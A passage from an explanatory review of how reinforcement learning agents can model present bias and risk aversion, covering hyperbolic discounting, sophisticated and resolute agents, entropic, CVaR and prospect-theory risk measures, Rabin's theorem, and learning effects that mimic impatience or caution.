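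A sophisticated agent's policy is hard to find with reinforcement learning. With exponential discounting, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly leads to its values. Eshwar and colleagues know of no equation that does this for a sophisticated agent, and the search has to cover every possible mixture of actions. Their algorithm slowly updates its estimate of the current policy's values and more quickly shifts probability towards the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that the algorithm has found an equilibrium if it converges, but they don't prove that it will converge.

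They tested it on another shopkeeper, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, and repeated runs found three different equilibria. For a shopkeeper starting with an empty shelf, these were worth between about 1,040 and 1,064 by the first day's weights. Always refilling the shelf was worth 1,228, but an impatient shopkeeper has a reason every day to depart from that policy, and one who does so naively gets 830.

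*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) proposed a learning method for sophisticated agents. Cao and Wang have since studied a method that starts with any policy, finds each self's best reply to it, and repeats. They add a small bonus for randomising, which turns each reply into a softmax. If discounting is strong enough, the policies converge quickly to a unique equilibrium. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the method ends up alternating between two policies forever, even though only one equilibrium exists. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* treats each time step as a separate decision maker with its own discount factor. It proves that an equilibrium exists but that finding one is EXPTIME-hard, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

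Having several equilibria is probably a bigger problem for modellers than computing one. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* cites a result by the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, who put quasi-hyperbolic households into a standard model of economic growth and found a continuum of equilibria. Even if β and δ are known exactly, a model like this doesn't determine how much a sophisticated household saves, so the modeller needs a further rule for choosing among the equilibria.

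### Keeping to the first plan

A resolute agent can use a version of the Bellman equation if it keeps track of the time:

Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + [d(t + 1)/d(t)] max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)

In the gym example, the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) is 1/2 at step 0 and 2/3 at step 1. At step 1, exercising is worth −16 + (2/3) × 30 = +4, so the agent exercises. At step 0, the plan is worth −1 + (1/2) × 4 = +1, as before. The equation works because each weight is now tied to a date rather than a delay, so the agent doesn't restart the discount function when it reaches step 1.

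Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derived the continuous-time form of this equation for general discount functions and trained a neural network to solve it. In one test, an agent with a steady income could spend it for an immediate reward or invest it and earn interest. The hyperbolic agent spent at first and invested later, because the one-step ratio rises and makes the agent more patient as time passes. This is the reverse of giving in to temptation, where a person plans to start saving next year but spends when next year comes.

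The multi-γ agent of Fedus and colleagues also lacks a clock, a fault found by Schultheis and colleagues and later by Moghimi and colleagues. Its policy is stationary, meaning that its action depends only on the state, but the best plan under hyperbolic discounting generally depends on the time as well. In the gym example, the average of −16 + 30γ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is −1, so the multi-γ agent would go home after buying a membership.

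Moghimi and colleagues' correction gives the agent the elapsed time and shifts weight towards the higher γs as time passes. On the Atari games, the corrected agent also did considerably better than a version that had the elapsed time but still reset its discounting at every step, so the gain didn't come just from having that information.

Both groups also object that a stationary policy cannot model preference reversals, which is only partly right. A stationary policy can't prescribe spending today and investing next year if the state is the same both times. But buying a gym membership changes the state, so a stationary policy can prescribe buying one and then going home without exercising. Skalse and Abate prove that every task that must end has a stationary naive policy and a stationary sophisticated one, but that some have no stationary resolute policy. So the objection applies to Fedus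 and colleagues' agent as a way of carrying out the best initial plan, but not as a model of somebody who gives in.

The corrected agent sticks to its original plan, as Moghimi and colleagues acknowledge by calling their solution optimal under pre-commitment. In another of their tests, an investor could save for an early goal or for a later one worth twice as much, and the hyperbolic version bought the early goal more often than the exponential one did. They call this a preference reversal, although the investor was following the plan it made at the outset. The correction makes the agent better at playing games but a worse model of people who abandon their plans, such as those who buy gym memberships and stay at home.

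### Are people naive or sophisticated?

Skalse and Abate leave open which of their three types fits people best, and the evidence is mixed. People who pay for commitment devices can't be wholly naive, because a naive person sees no need for one. The economist Frank Schilbach reported in 2019 that people on low incomes wanted to commit themselves to staying sober. They can't be wholly resolute either, because a resolute person would stay sober without such a commitment.

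On the other hand, many students put off their work until just before the deadline, as the naive student does. Coletta and colleagues cite a 1986 study of 379 psychology undergraduates by Rothblum and colleagues, in which those who described themselves as procrastinators also took their self-paced quizzes later. These students seem to know their own habits, but that doesn't make them sophisticated, because a student can admit to putting off every essay so far and still expect to start the next one on time.

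Economists also model people as partially naive, meaning that they expect to be present-biased in future but underestimate how much. In the report-writing task, a student whose β is 0.4 might believe that it will be 0.5 from tomorrow. On day 2, she predicts that on day 3 she would compare 4 with 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 and wait, so she writes immediately, as the sophisticated student does. If she believes that her future β will be 0.6, she predicts that on day 3 she would compare 4 with 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and write, so she waits, and keeps waiting until day 4. Her behaviour changes at a believed β of 4/7, or about 0.57. A modeller needs to know both her actual present bias and the present bias she expects to have, and the day she hands in one report is not enough to determine either.

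## How can risk aversion be built into an agent?

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 10 and a coin toss that gives 20 or nothing. The toss gives 10 on average, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent values both options equally. Many people would take the certain 10. To get an agent to do the same, a modeller has to change how it values a spread of possible returns.

The methods are easiest to compare by their certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble. For an ordinary agent, the toss has a certainty equivalent of 10, and an agent with a lower one refuses the toss.

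### Curved utility

In the oldest method, used in the sweets example, the agent maximises the average of u(G), where G is the return and u is a concave (flattening) function such as the square root. With the square root, the toss has an average utility of half of √20, or about 2.24. This equals √5, so the certainty equivalent is 5.

Applying a concave function to each step's reward has different effects from applying it to the whole return. Chan and colleagues apply a logarithm to each reward separately, which leaves the Bellman equation intact. But an agent like this also dislikes uneven rewards when nothing is uncertain. With a square root on each step, two rewards of 10 are worth 6.3 and a single reward of 20 is worth 4.5. If the person dislikes risk but doesn't mind when the money comes, the modeller has to apply the function to the whole return, and the ordinary Bellman equation no longer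 works.

### Penalising the spread

Another method subtracts a penalty for variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

mean − (η/2) × variance

The toss has a variance of 100, so with η = 0.1 it is worth 10 − 5 = 5. This formula penalises deviations above the mean as heavily as equal deviations below it, so it can give a free lottery ticket a negative value. For example, a toss for 50 or nothing has a mean of 25 and a variance of 625, so it is worth 25 − 31.25 = −6.25.

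The entropic measure avoids this by using an exponential:

−(1/η) log E[e^(−ηG)]

Here E is the average over outcomes. With η = 0.1, the two outcomes of the toss become e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁰ = 1. Their average is 0.568, and the certainty equivalent is about 5.7. When η is small, the formula gives nearly the same result as mean minus variance (both give 9.5 at η = 0.01). Unlike with mean minus variance, a bigger prize never lowers the certainty equivalent.

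Raising the prize from 20 to 200, however, raises the certainty equivalent only to 6.9, and no prize can raise it above (log 2)/η, or 6.93. The value of η also depends on the units of reward. An η of 0.1 when rewards are in dollars becomes 0.001 when they are in cents, so a modeller can't take η from one experiment and use it where rewards have a different scale.

The entropic measure is popular partly because it is easy to compute. The exponential of a sum is a product, so rewards already received factor out of the comparison between actions. The agent can therefore work backwards one step at a time, almost as it does with the Bellman equation. If it discounts, its effective η shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, so it must also keep track of the time step.

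### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst half. The worst half of the toss is the half that pays nothing, so its CVaR is 0. If the modeller widens the share to the worst three-quarters, it rises to 6.7. For a worst share ρ, the formula is:

max over s of { s − (1/ρ) E[max(s − G, 0)] }

The number s is a threshold, and the agent incurs a penalty of 1/ρ for each unit it falls below s. The best s is at the edge of the worst share.

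CVaR is a "coherent" risk measure. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) defines such measures by four conditions on costs. Lowering the cost in every outcome can't raise the risk. Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by exactly that amount. Doubling all the costs doubles the risk. The risk of two costs combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. Mean minus variance fails the first condition, and the entropic measure fails the doubling condition.

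A coherent risk measure can still be a poor model of people. CVaR ignores all outcomes outside the worst share, so an agent that considers only the worst half would take a sure 10 over a coin toss that pays 20 million or nothing.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe the choices people actually make, and revised it as cumulative prospect theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −λx^0.88, where λ = 2.25 measures loss aversion.

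They also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^q / (p^q + (1 − p)^q)^(1/q)

The exponent q is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. "Cumulative" means it acts on the chance of doing at least as well (or, for losses, at least as badly) as a given outcome, rather than on each outcome's own probability. For a single prize, these two probabilities are the same.

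The probability of winning 20 on the toss is 0.5, which gets a weight of 0.42. The prize has a value of 20^0.88, or 13.96, so the toss has a value of 5.87, the same as a sure 7.5. Without the weighting, it would be equivalent to a sure 9.1. Most of the caution therefore comes from the distorted probability rather than the curve. Loss aversion plays no part because the toss involves no losses.

The 1992 parameters are medians from 25 graduate students, who were paid a flat fee to choose between gambles and lists of sure amounts. Their median certainty equivalents for an even chance of $50, $100 or $200 were $21, $36 and $76, or 36% to 42% of the prize. The formula gives 37% for every prize. The formula also allows for risk seeking, which a concave utility curve can't do. The students valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payout. They also considered an even chance of losing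 $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42, so they would rather take that gamble than lose $50 for certain.

The modeller still has to choose the reference point. If the agent starts from nothing, the prize in the toss has to rise from 20 to about 27 before the agent prefers the toss to the sure 10. But if the agent regards the 10 as already its own, losing the toss counts as a loss of 10. Winning then has to add about 27 to that 10, so the prize has to reach about 37, even though the final amounts for any given prize are the same in both cases.

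These parameters don't fully reproduce even the students' own choices. They imply that a person would need a possible gain of about $274 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss, but the median student asked for $202. The medians of the separate parameters, when combined, don't describe the median person. Estimates of loss aversion also vary considerably between studies. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model problematic and put more weight on the pattern of choices than on the parameter estimates.

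All the methods refuse the toss for 20, but they disagree widely when the prize is 200:

| Method | Certainty equivalent of 20 or nothing | Certainty equivalent of 200 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 100 |
| Square-root utility | 5 | 50 |
| Mean minus variance, η = 0.1 | 5 | −400 |
| Entropic, η = 0.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 0 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | 7.5 | 75 |

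### Rabin's theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin turned this problem of scale into a general objection to curved utility in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000). Suppose somebody would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If a concave utility of wealth is the reason, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

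*Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) gives a short proof. The refusal means that the next $110 adds no more utility than the last $100 did. Because the utility curve flattens, the last $100 was worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110. So each $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 before it. All possible gains together are then worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 times as much as the next $110. Each $110 lost, meanwhile, hurts at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Eight of these losses, or $880, add up to more than 12 times the value of the next $110, so they outweigh any gain.

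The theorem doesn't require the person to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Balter and colleagues calculate that a person who has $290,000, and is known to refuse the small bet only at wealth levels up to $300,000, must still refuse to risk $1,000 for a gain of $2.4 million.

The entropic agent with η = 0.1 refuses every 50-50 bet with a possible loss of 7, however large the possible gain. An agent with the 1992 prospect theory parameters also refuses the 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, but it accepts a possible loss of $1,000 if the possible gain is more than about $2,740.

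One reply is to doubt the premise that anybody refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. A person with logarithmic utility, for example, refuses it only if their total wealth is below $1,100. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, use empirical estimates of risk aversion to conclude that turning down small gambles is consistent with expected utility theory. But there is some evidence for the premise. In a 2013 experiment by Cox and colleagues, most of 41 German students preferred a sure sum to an even chance of getting €110 more or €100 less than that sum, for sums from €3,000 to €110,000.

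Another reply keeps wealth as the thing that people value but lets them distort probabilities. Someone who gives an even chance a weight below 10/21, or 0.476, will refuse to risk $10 to win $11 even if their utility is linear in wealth. The 1992 weight of 0.42 is low enough. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested this explanation on 77 students in Rotterdam, of whom 88% refused an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. The researchers then measured the probability to which each student gave a weight of one half, which averaged 0.63. When they offered the €11 with this probability instead of an even chance, 74% still refused.

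Rabin's own explanation was loss aversion. To test it, Bleichrodt and colleagues presented the same final amounts in two ways. When the €10 was presented as a possible loss, 78% of participants chose the safe option. When the choice was between a sure €10 and a roughly even chance of €21 or nothing, which is almost the same as the toss for 20, 62% chose the safe option. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference dependence explains the paradox. The difference is evidence against any theory in which only final wealth matters. But it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a majority still chose the safe option when no loss was presented, so loss aversion is probably not the whole explanation for caution over small sums.

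Part of the dispute is about what "expected utility" means, since some economists use the term even when utility depends on gains rather than wealth. Reinforcement learning agents usually fit this wider definition, because their return starts from zero in each episode (one complete run of the task) and doesn't include savings. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out applying a curved utility function to an agent's return, but it is still a reason not to estimate η from small gambles and then use it to predict decisions about houses or pensions.

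### Learning the whole spread of returns

An ordinary agent that plays the toss many times learns only its average, 10. It can't work out any of the risk measures from that number. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the whole distribution of returns. This distribution is often stored as a list of quantiles, values that divide the outcomes into equal shares. With four quantiles, the agent would learn 0, 0, 20 and 20 for the toss, and 10, 10, 10 and 10 for the sure amount. It can then work out the CVaR, the variance or the average utility of either option.

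The learning rule is the Bellman equation applied to distributions. To find the distribution of returns from an action, the agent takes the distribution for the next state, multiplies every value in it by γ and adds the reward. If there are several possible next states, it mixes the resulting distributions. This rule isn't enough to make the agent cautious about its whole return. According to *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), earlier methods of planning with distributions could solve only problems that ordinary dynamic programming could already solve, because their policies depended only on the current state.

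### What the agent has already won

An agent whose utility is the square root of its total return is offered a choice halfway through an episode between a sure 8 and a fair coin toss for 20 or nothing. If it has won nothing so far, the toss is worth a sure 5 to it, so it takes the 8. If it has already won 100, the toss will leave it with 100 or 120. The average of their square roots is 10.48, which is the square root of 109.8, so the toss is worth 9.8 and the agent prefers it. The state doesn't include past winnings, so it is the same in both cases, and a policy that depends only on the state can't be right in both.

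In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) cite a result that an agent maximising the expected utility of its total reward can always ignore its past winnings only if its utility function is linear or exponential. With any other utility function, the agent needs some memory, but not of the whole history. Lepel and Barakat prove that the current state, the time and the total won so far are enough for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the final total.

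Pires and colleagues call this running total the stock, an idea they take from work by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott in 2011. Writing m for the stock, the update is:

m(t + 1) = (m(t) + r(t + 1)) / γ

Dividing by γ converts past winnings into the units of the current step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 becomes a stock of 10 one step later, because the agent counts 9 now as equal to 10 then. At every step, the stock plus the future return is proportional to the total that the agent cared about at the start. The agent can therefore treat the stock as part of the state and work one step at a time again. Moghimi and colleagues extend the method to other discount functions by dividing by d(t + 1)/d(t) and adding the time step to the state.

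The starting stock doesn't have to be zero. To optimise CVaR, the modeller sets it to −s, so that the agent ends above zero only if its return exceeds the threshold s. The agent learns the policy that minimises shortfalls for each starting stock, and the modeller then picks the s that gives the highest value. A similar search works for mean minus variance. Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with different scores, depending on the starting stock it was given.

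Prospect theory is harder to build in, because probability weighting breaks the step-by-step calculation even if the agent knows its stock. Lepel and Barakat use a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays many complete episodes, and the algorithm ranks their totals to estimate how much weight each one should get. It then makes the actions in episodes with high weighted values more likely. The method converges, but possibly to a policy that is better only than similar policies. It also takes the value and weighting functions as given, so the modeller has to get them from surveys or experiments.

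Lepel and Barakat also prove that the best policy under prospect theory may have to be random. Suppose an agent uses the 1992 weighting for gains and, for simplicity, a straight-line value function. It can choose between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 200, which it values at 11.1. It values tossing a coin to decide between them at 11.3, because it overweights the smallest chances most strongly. But if the coin selects the sure 10, an agent that values its options again will prefer the 1% chance of 200. It has the same problem as the gym member in the last section, although no discounting is involved.

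### Judging risk afresh at every step

The modeller can avoid the stock by applying the risk measure at each step, to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective in this nested form, with one risk measure inside another:

ρ₀[ r₀ + γρ₁[ r₁ + γρ₂[ r₂ + … ] ] ]

Here each ρ is a risk measure that replaces an average. An ordinary policy is then enough, because the calculation doesn't depend on the rewards the agent has already received.

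The two approaches can give very different values. Suppose the agent plays the toss for 20 twice, without discounting. The total is 0 a quarter of the time, 20 half the time and 40 a quarter of the time. The worst half of these totals averages 10, which is the value over the whole episode. If risk is instead assessed afresh at each step, the second toss is worth 0 whatever happened in the first, so the pair is also worth 0. With 100 tosses, the worst half of the totals averages about 920, but the step-by-step value is still 0. The entropic measure gives the same value both ways when there is no discounting, because it ignores past winnings.

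People can behave rather like the step-by-step agent, even though it looks absurdly cautious. Rabin retells the story of a colleague of Paul Samuelson's who turned down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. A hundred such bets gain $5,000 on average and have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. Rabin suggests that people might turn down one bet a day for 100 days but accept all 100 together. An agent that judges risk afresh at each step can do both, depending on whether the modeller treats the bets as 100 steps or as one. The length of a step therefore affects how risk-averse the agent is, just as it affects the meaning of γ.

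Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent learns by a modified form of Q-learning. Before revising an estimate, it passes the prediction error, the gap between what it got and what it expected, through a value function like the one in prospect theory. With an exponent of 0.88 and losses weighted by λ = 2.25, its estimate for the toss settles at 5.7, where the transformed errors from getting nothing and getting 20 cancel out. The match with the entropic value is a coincidence. Full prospect theory gave 7.5 with the same parameters because it defines a loss as an outcome below the reference point, while this agent treats any result worse than expected as a loss. Parameters from one model therefore can't simply be used in the other. Learning faster from bad surprises than from good ones has a similar effect to transforming the errors.

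Ramasubramanian and colleagues also apply prospect theory step by step, but in their equation the agent averages over possible next states before any distortion. Prospect theory therefore changes only how the agent treats chance in the immediate cost. If the toss led to a rich state or a poor one instead of paying out at once, this agent would value it at its plain average.

### When time and risk interact

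A modeller who has chosen a discount function and a risk measure can't predict an agent's choices by considering each separately. Moghimi and colleagues show this with their grid world, in which an agent picks one of six targets. Target 1 pays 40 or nothing at step 1, and target 2 pays 70 or nothing at step 3. Target 3 pays 40 or 10 at step 5, target 4 a sure 20 at step 7, target 5 pays 70 or 20 at step 9, and target 6 pays 40 or 30 at step 11. The two payoffs of each risky target are equally likely. The agent maximises either its average return or the entropic measure, and the best target is different in all six cases:

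| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Target 2 | Target 1 |
| Entropic, η = 0.5 | Target 3 | Target 5 |
| Entropic, η = 1.5 | Target 4 | Target 6 |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moves the risk-neutral agent to an earlier target but both risk-averse agents to later ones. The risk-neutral agent is choosing between the first two targets, and over such short delays the hyperbolic agent is, as before, less patient. The risk-averse agents reject those two targets, which may pay nothing. Each target is worth only (log 2)/η to them, or 1.4 for η = 0.5, because the prizes are large enough to reach the entropic ceiling. They choose among the later targets, where the hyperbolic curve is flatter. Between steps 5 and 9, the hyperbolic discount weight falls to 60% of its step-5 value, while the exponential weight falls to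 41%.

Risk aversion can reduce the effect of the discount curve. In Moghimi and colleagues' test with the investor who could save for an early goal or a late one, strong risk aversion made the investor take the early goal as soon as there was enough money. The two kinds of discounting then differed less than they did for a risk-neutral investor.

The results on the grid also depend on the agent judging the whole return from the start, so that discounting shrinks a distant gamble before the agent judges its risk. For the hyperbolic agent, target 5's payoffs of 70 or 20 become 7 or 2, a much milder gamble. An agent that judged risk afresh at each step would value the gamble at full size when it got there, and only then discount the result. With η = 0.5, judging risk this way would move the exponential agent from target 3 to target 4, and the hyperbolic agent from target 5 to target 6. The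 choices for η = 1.5 wouldn't change, so the six combinations would give only four different plans.

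## Can short-sighted or cautious behaviour arise without impatience or dislike of risk?

An agent that aims only to earn the most on average may still turn down the toss for 20 or nothing, because it has learned the wrong value for the toss or can't work the value out. An agent that cares equally about every day may take a smaller, earlier reward because it can't plan far ahead or doubts that the later reward will come. A modeller who treats such agents as risk-averse or impatient will predict the wrong response when circumstances change, for example when somebody tells the agents the odds.

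### Learning faster from bad surprises

Suppose that after each toss, a learner moves its estimate of the toss's value 0.1 of the way towards a result that is better than expected, but 0.2 of the way towards one that is worse. If the estimate is q, a win raises it by 0.1 × (20 − q) and a loss lowers it by 0.2 × q. These changes balance when q is about 6.7, so the learner will then prefer a sure 7, although the toss has paid 20 half the time.

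Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed this kind of learner in 2002. Their rule multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, where κ (kappa) is between −1 and 1. The rates above correspond to κ = 1/3. This rule is a straight-line version of Ratliff and Mazumdar's, so an agent with a single learning rate and a loss aversion λ of 2 would also learn 6.7.

Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. In 2012, Yael Niv and colleagues scanned the brains of people learning by trial and error what different symbols paid. One symbol always paid 20 cents, and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. The researchers inferred a learned value for each symbol from activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to reward. The learned value of the risky symbol rose and fell with people's willingness to choose it.

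Unequal learning rates should also affect learning when there is no gamble. If a sure payment falls from 10 to 5, this learner's estimate closes a fifth of the remaining gap with each payment, but if the payment rises from 5 to 10, it closes only a tenth. A risk-averse agent with equal learning rates would adjust equally fast in both directions. These unequal rates can't explain a liking for long shots. The learner's estimate for a 1% chance of 200 settles at about 1, half the average payout, while the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued that chance at 10.

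### Giving up after a bad run

Even with equal learning rates, a learner can become cautious because its choices determine which options it learns about. Suppose it remembers only the last result of each option and always picks the option that did better. If it has already tried the sure 10 and then tries the toss, it keeps playing as long as the toss gives 20. After the first 0, which comes on the second toss on average, it switches to the sure 10 and never returns.

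Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Remembering every result doesn't prevent the effect. If the learner averages all its results and quits when the average falls below 10, it has a 69% chance of quitting within five plays, and it will eventually quit with probability 1. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains why learners tend to underrate options. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates it stops getting the results that would correct its estimate. He proves that the bias remains even if the learner only chooses the option less often instead of dropping it.

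Occasional experiments therefore help only a little. Suppose the learner with the one-result memory tries the option that looks worse on one step in twenty. After a 0, it takes 20 steps on average to try the toss again, but after a 20 it plays again almost at once and soon gets another 0. In the long run it picks the toss only 9.5% of the time, although both options pay 10 on average. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves a more general result for ε-greedy, a standard algorithm that usually picks the option with the highest estimate and sometimes picks at random. When it chooses between a sure payment and gambles with the same average and symmetric continuous outcomes, the probability that it picks the sure payment approaches 1.

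A modeller can produce a cautious agent by accident. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent trained with its risk parameter set to zero was still slightly risk-averse.

An experimenter can distinguish the hot stove effect from a dislike of risk by showing people what the toss would have paid each time they turned it down. People who had only underestimated the toss should start accepting it again, while those who dislike risk should keep turning it down.

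Impatience can also look like caution, because trying something new means giving up reward now for a chance of more later. *Why wait?* gives a formula for choosing between a safe option and a risky one that gives a reward of 1 every time if it is good and 0 if it is bad, where a single try reveals which. Suppose the safe option gives 0.5 and the risky one has a 30% chance of being good. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no aversion to risk tries the risky option, and would do so even if the safe one gave 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.3, also with no aversion to risk, tries it only if the safe option gives less than 0.38.

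### Described and experienced odds

People also choose differently depending on whether they read the odds or learn them from experience. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a sure 3 or an 80% chance of 4. Of those who read a description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned about the options by drawing as many samples as they liked from each. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. People who read about a gamble tend to give too much weight to its rare outcome, here the 20% chance of nothing, while people who sample it tend to give that outcome too little.

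Cautious behaviour can come partly from small samples. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of a prize on each draw has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. They may then turn the option down without disliking risk or distorting any probability, so a modeller needs to check which outcomes they saw before fitting η.

This gap complicates the use of prospect theory in reinforcement learning agents. The 1992 parameters were estimated from choices between written gambles, but the agent learns from experience. If it has seen only a few outcomes, it may already underweight the rare ones, and the weighting function is then applied to the wrong probabilities.

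### Looking only part of the way ahead

Short-sightedness can come from a search that ends too soon. Suppose a planner works through a plan one step at a time, with a 10% chance of stopping at each step. A reward t steps away enters the calculation with probability 0.9ᵗ. On average, the planner gives that reward the same weight as an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 would, even though it doesn't discount the rewards it considers.

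In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues found that people planning a sequence of moves tend to stop examining a branch when they meet a large loss, even if this costs them money. The researchers call this pruning. Each move in their experiment won or lost a known amount, and participants sometimes had to accept a large loss to reach a larger gain. Suppose one path loses 70 and then gains 140, while another gains 20 and then loses 20. The first is better by 70, but a person who stops at the loss of 70 takes the second. An agent with γ below 0.56 would do the same.

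On paths without a large loss, a person who prunes can look further ahead, while a discounting agent still uses the same γ. A diagram that shows the total for each path should also help the person but not change the agent's choices.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson offer another explanation, in which the agent is perfectly patient but imagines the future imprecisely. Its impression of a future event is right on average, with an error whose variance grows in proportion to the delay. A sensible agent trusts a vague impression less and moves its estimate towards the value of a typical event. If that typical value is zero, an event t steps away that is really worth u gets an average estimate of:

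u / (1 + kt)

Here k is the variance of the error per step, divided by the variance in how good events really are. This is the hyperbola from earlier, but k now measures imprecision instead of impatience. People who know an area well should therefore have a lower k for decisions in it.

Gabaix and Laibson also point out that such an agent has no use for commitment. If it changes its mind as a reward gets closer, that is because it now sees the reward more clearly. People who pay to restrict their own future choices must therefore have some other problem, perhaps in addition to seeing distant rewards unclearly.

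### Rewards that may never arrive

A child who believes the second sweet has only a 40% chance of appearing should take the first one, because waiting is worth 0.8 sweets on average. Celeste Kidd and colleagues tested this idea in 2013 with 28 young children. Before the marshmallow test, a researcher promised each child better art materials and either brought them or came back without them. Nine of the 14 children with the reliable researcher waited the full 15 minutes for a second marshmallow, compared with one of the other 14. A modeller who fitted γ to each group would find a large difference in patience, even though the children were assigned to the groups at random.

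False beliefs about the effects of one's own actions work similarly, as with the app user who thought that an exercise session would help only one time in ten. In both cases, a modeller can ask people what they expect, or let them see the rewards arrive. If people start to wait after seeing the rewards arrive, their short-sighted behaviour came from their beliefs.

Uncertainty about the risk can also produce preference reversals. The earlier mixture of γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, for example, could describe somebody who doesn't know whether the daily chance of losing a reward is 50% or 1%. *Why wait?* generalises this to a whole family of curves:

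d(t) = (1 + ht/n)⁻ⁿ

Here h is the average risk per unit of time, and n is larger when the agent is more certain of that risk. With n = 1, the curve is the ordinary hyperbola, and as n grows, it approaches exponential discounting.

The risk of dying is much too small to explain measured impatience. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) estimated that people in their experiment discounted money by about 4% a month, or 39% a year. *Why wait?* puts the yearly risk of death at ages around 65 at roughly 1% to 1.6%. Broken promises and spoiled goods are more common than deaths, but they can't fully explain the impatience either, because Enke and colleagues told participants to assume that every payment would arrive and still found steep, roughly hyperbolic discounting.

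### Slow growth that looks like impatience

*Why wait?*, by Elias Tannira and Luís Bettencourt, starts from the rule that waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it. Only the difference between the two rates matters. Suppose one person discounts at 6% a year and expects her savings to grow at 5%, while another discounts at 2% and expects growth of 1%. Both lose 1% a year by waiting, so both spend the money now, and their choices don't reveal which of them is more patient.

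A person can appear to become more impatient even when their discount rate hasn't changed. Suppose a prize grows by $1 a day and an agent discounts exponentially at 5% a day. If the choice is between $15 on day 15 and $20 on day 20, the agent waits for the $20. If the choice is between $20 on day 20 and $25 on day 25, it takes the $20. Both choices offer an extra $5 for waiting five days, but that is a 33% increase in the first choice and a 25% increase in the second.

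Risk aversion can enter the same calculation. If an asset grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, an agent with risk aversion η acts as if it grew at:

g − ησ²/2

With growth of 6%, volatility of 20% and risk aversion of η = 2, the effective growth is only 2%. An agent that discounts at 3% therefore sells immediately, although it would wait if the 6% growth were guaranteed. An observer could easily mistake its risk aversion for impatience.

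The effect is strongest near subsistence, the minimum a person needs to live on. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, a person with η = 2 whose resources are 10% above this minimum has an effective risk aversion of 22. Such a person can hardly save, and standard methods would estimate a very high discount rate for them even if they were as patient as anyone else. This could explain part of the link between poverty and steep discounting, and higher or steadier incomes would then make people behave more patiently. The paper is theoretical, so it shows that growth can mimic discounting but not how often it does. To find out, Tannira and Bettencourt propose experiments that vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the risk of losing them.

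### Caution without any risk

Some of the most disputed recent evidence concerns whether people can calculate what a gamble is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and ten held nothing. The set paid either the contents of one random box (a lottery) or the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50 (a "deterministic mirror"). The mirror carries no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

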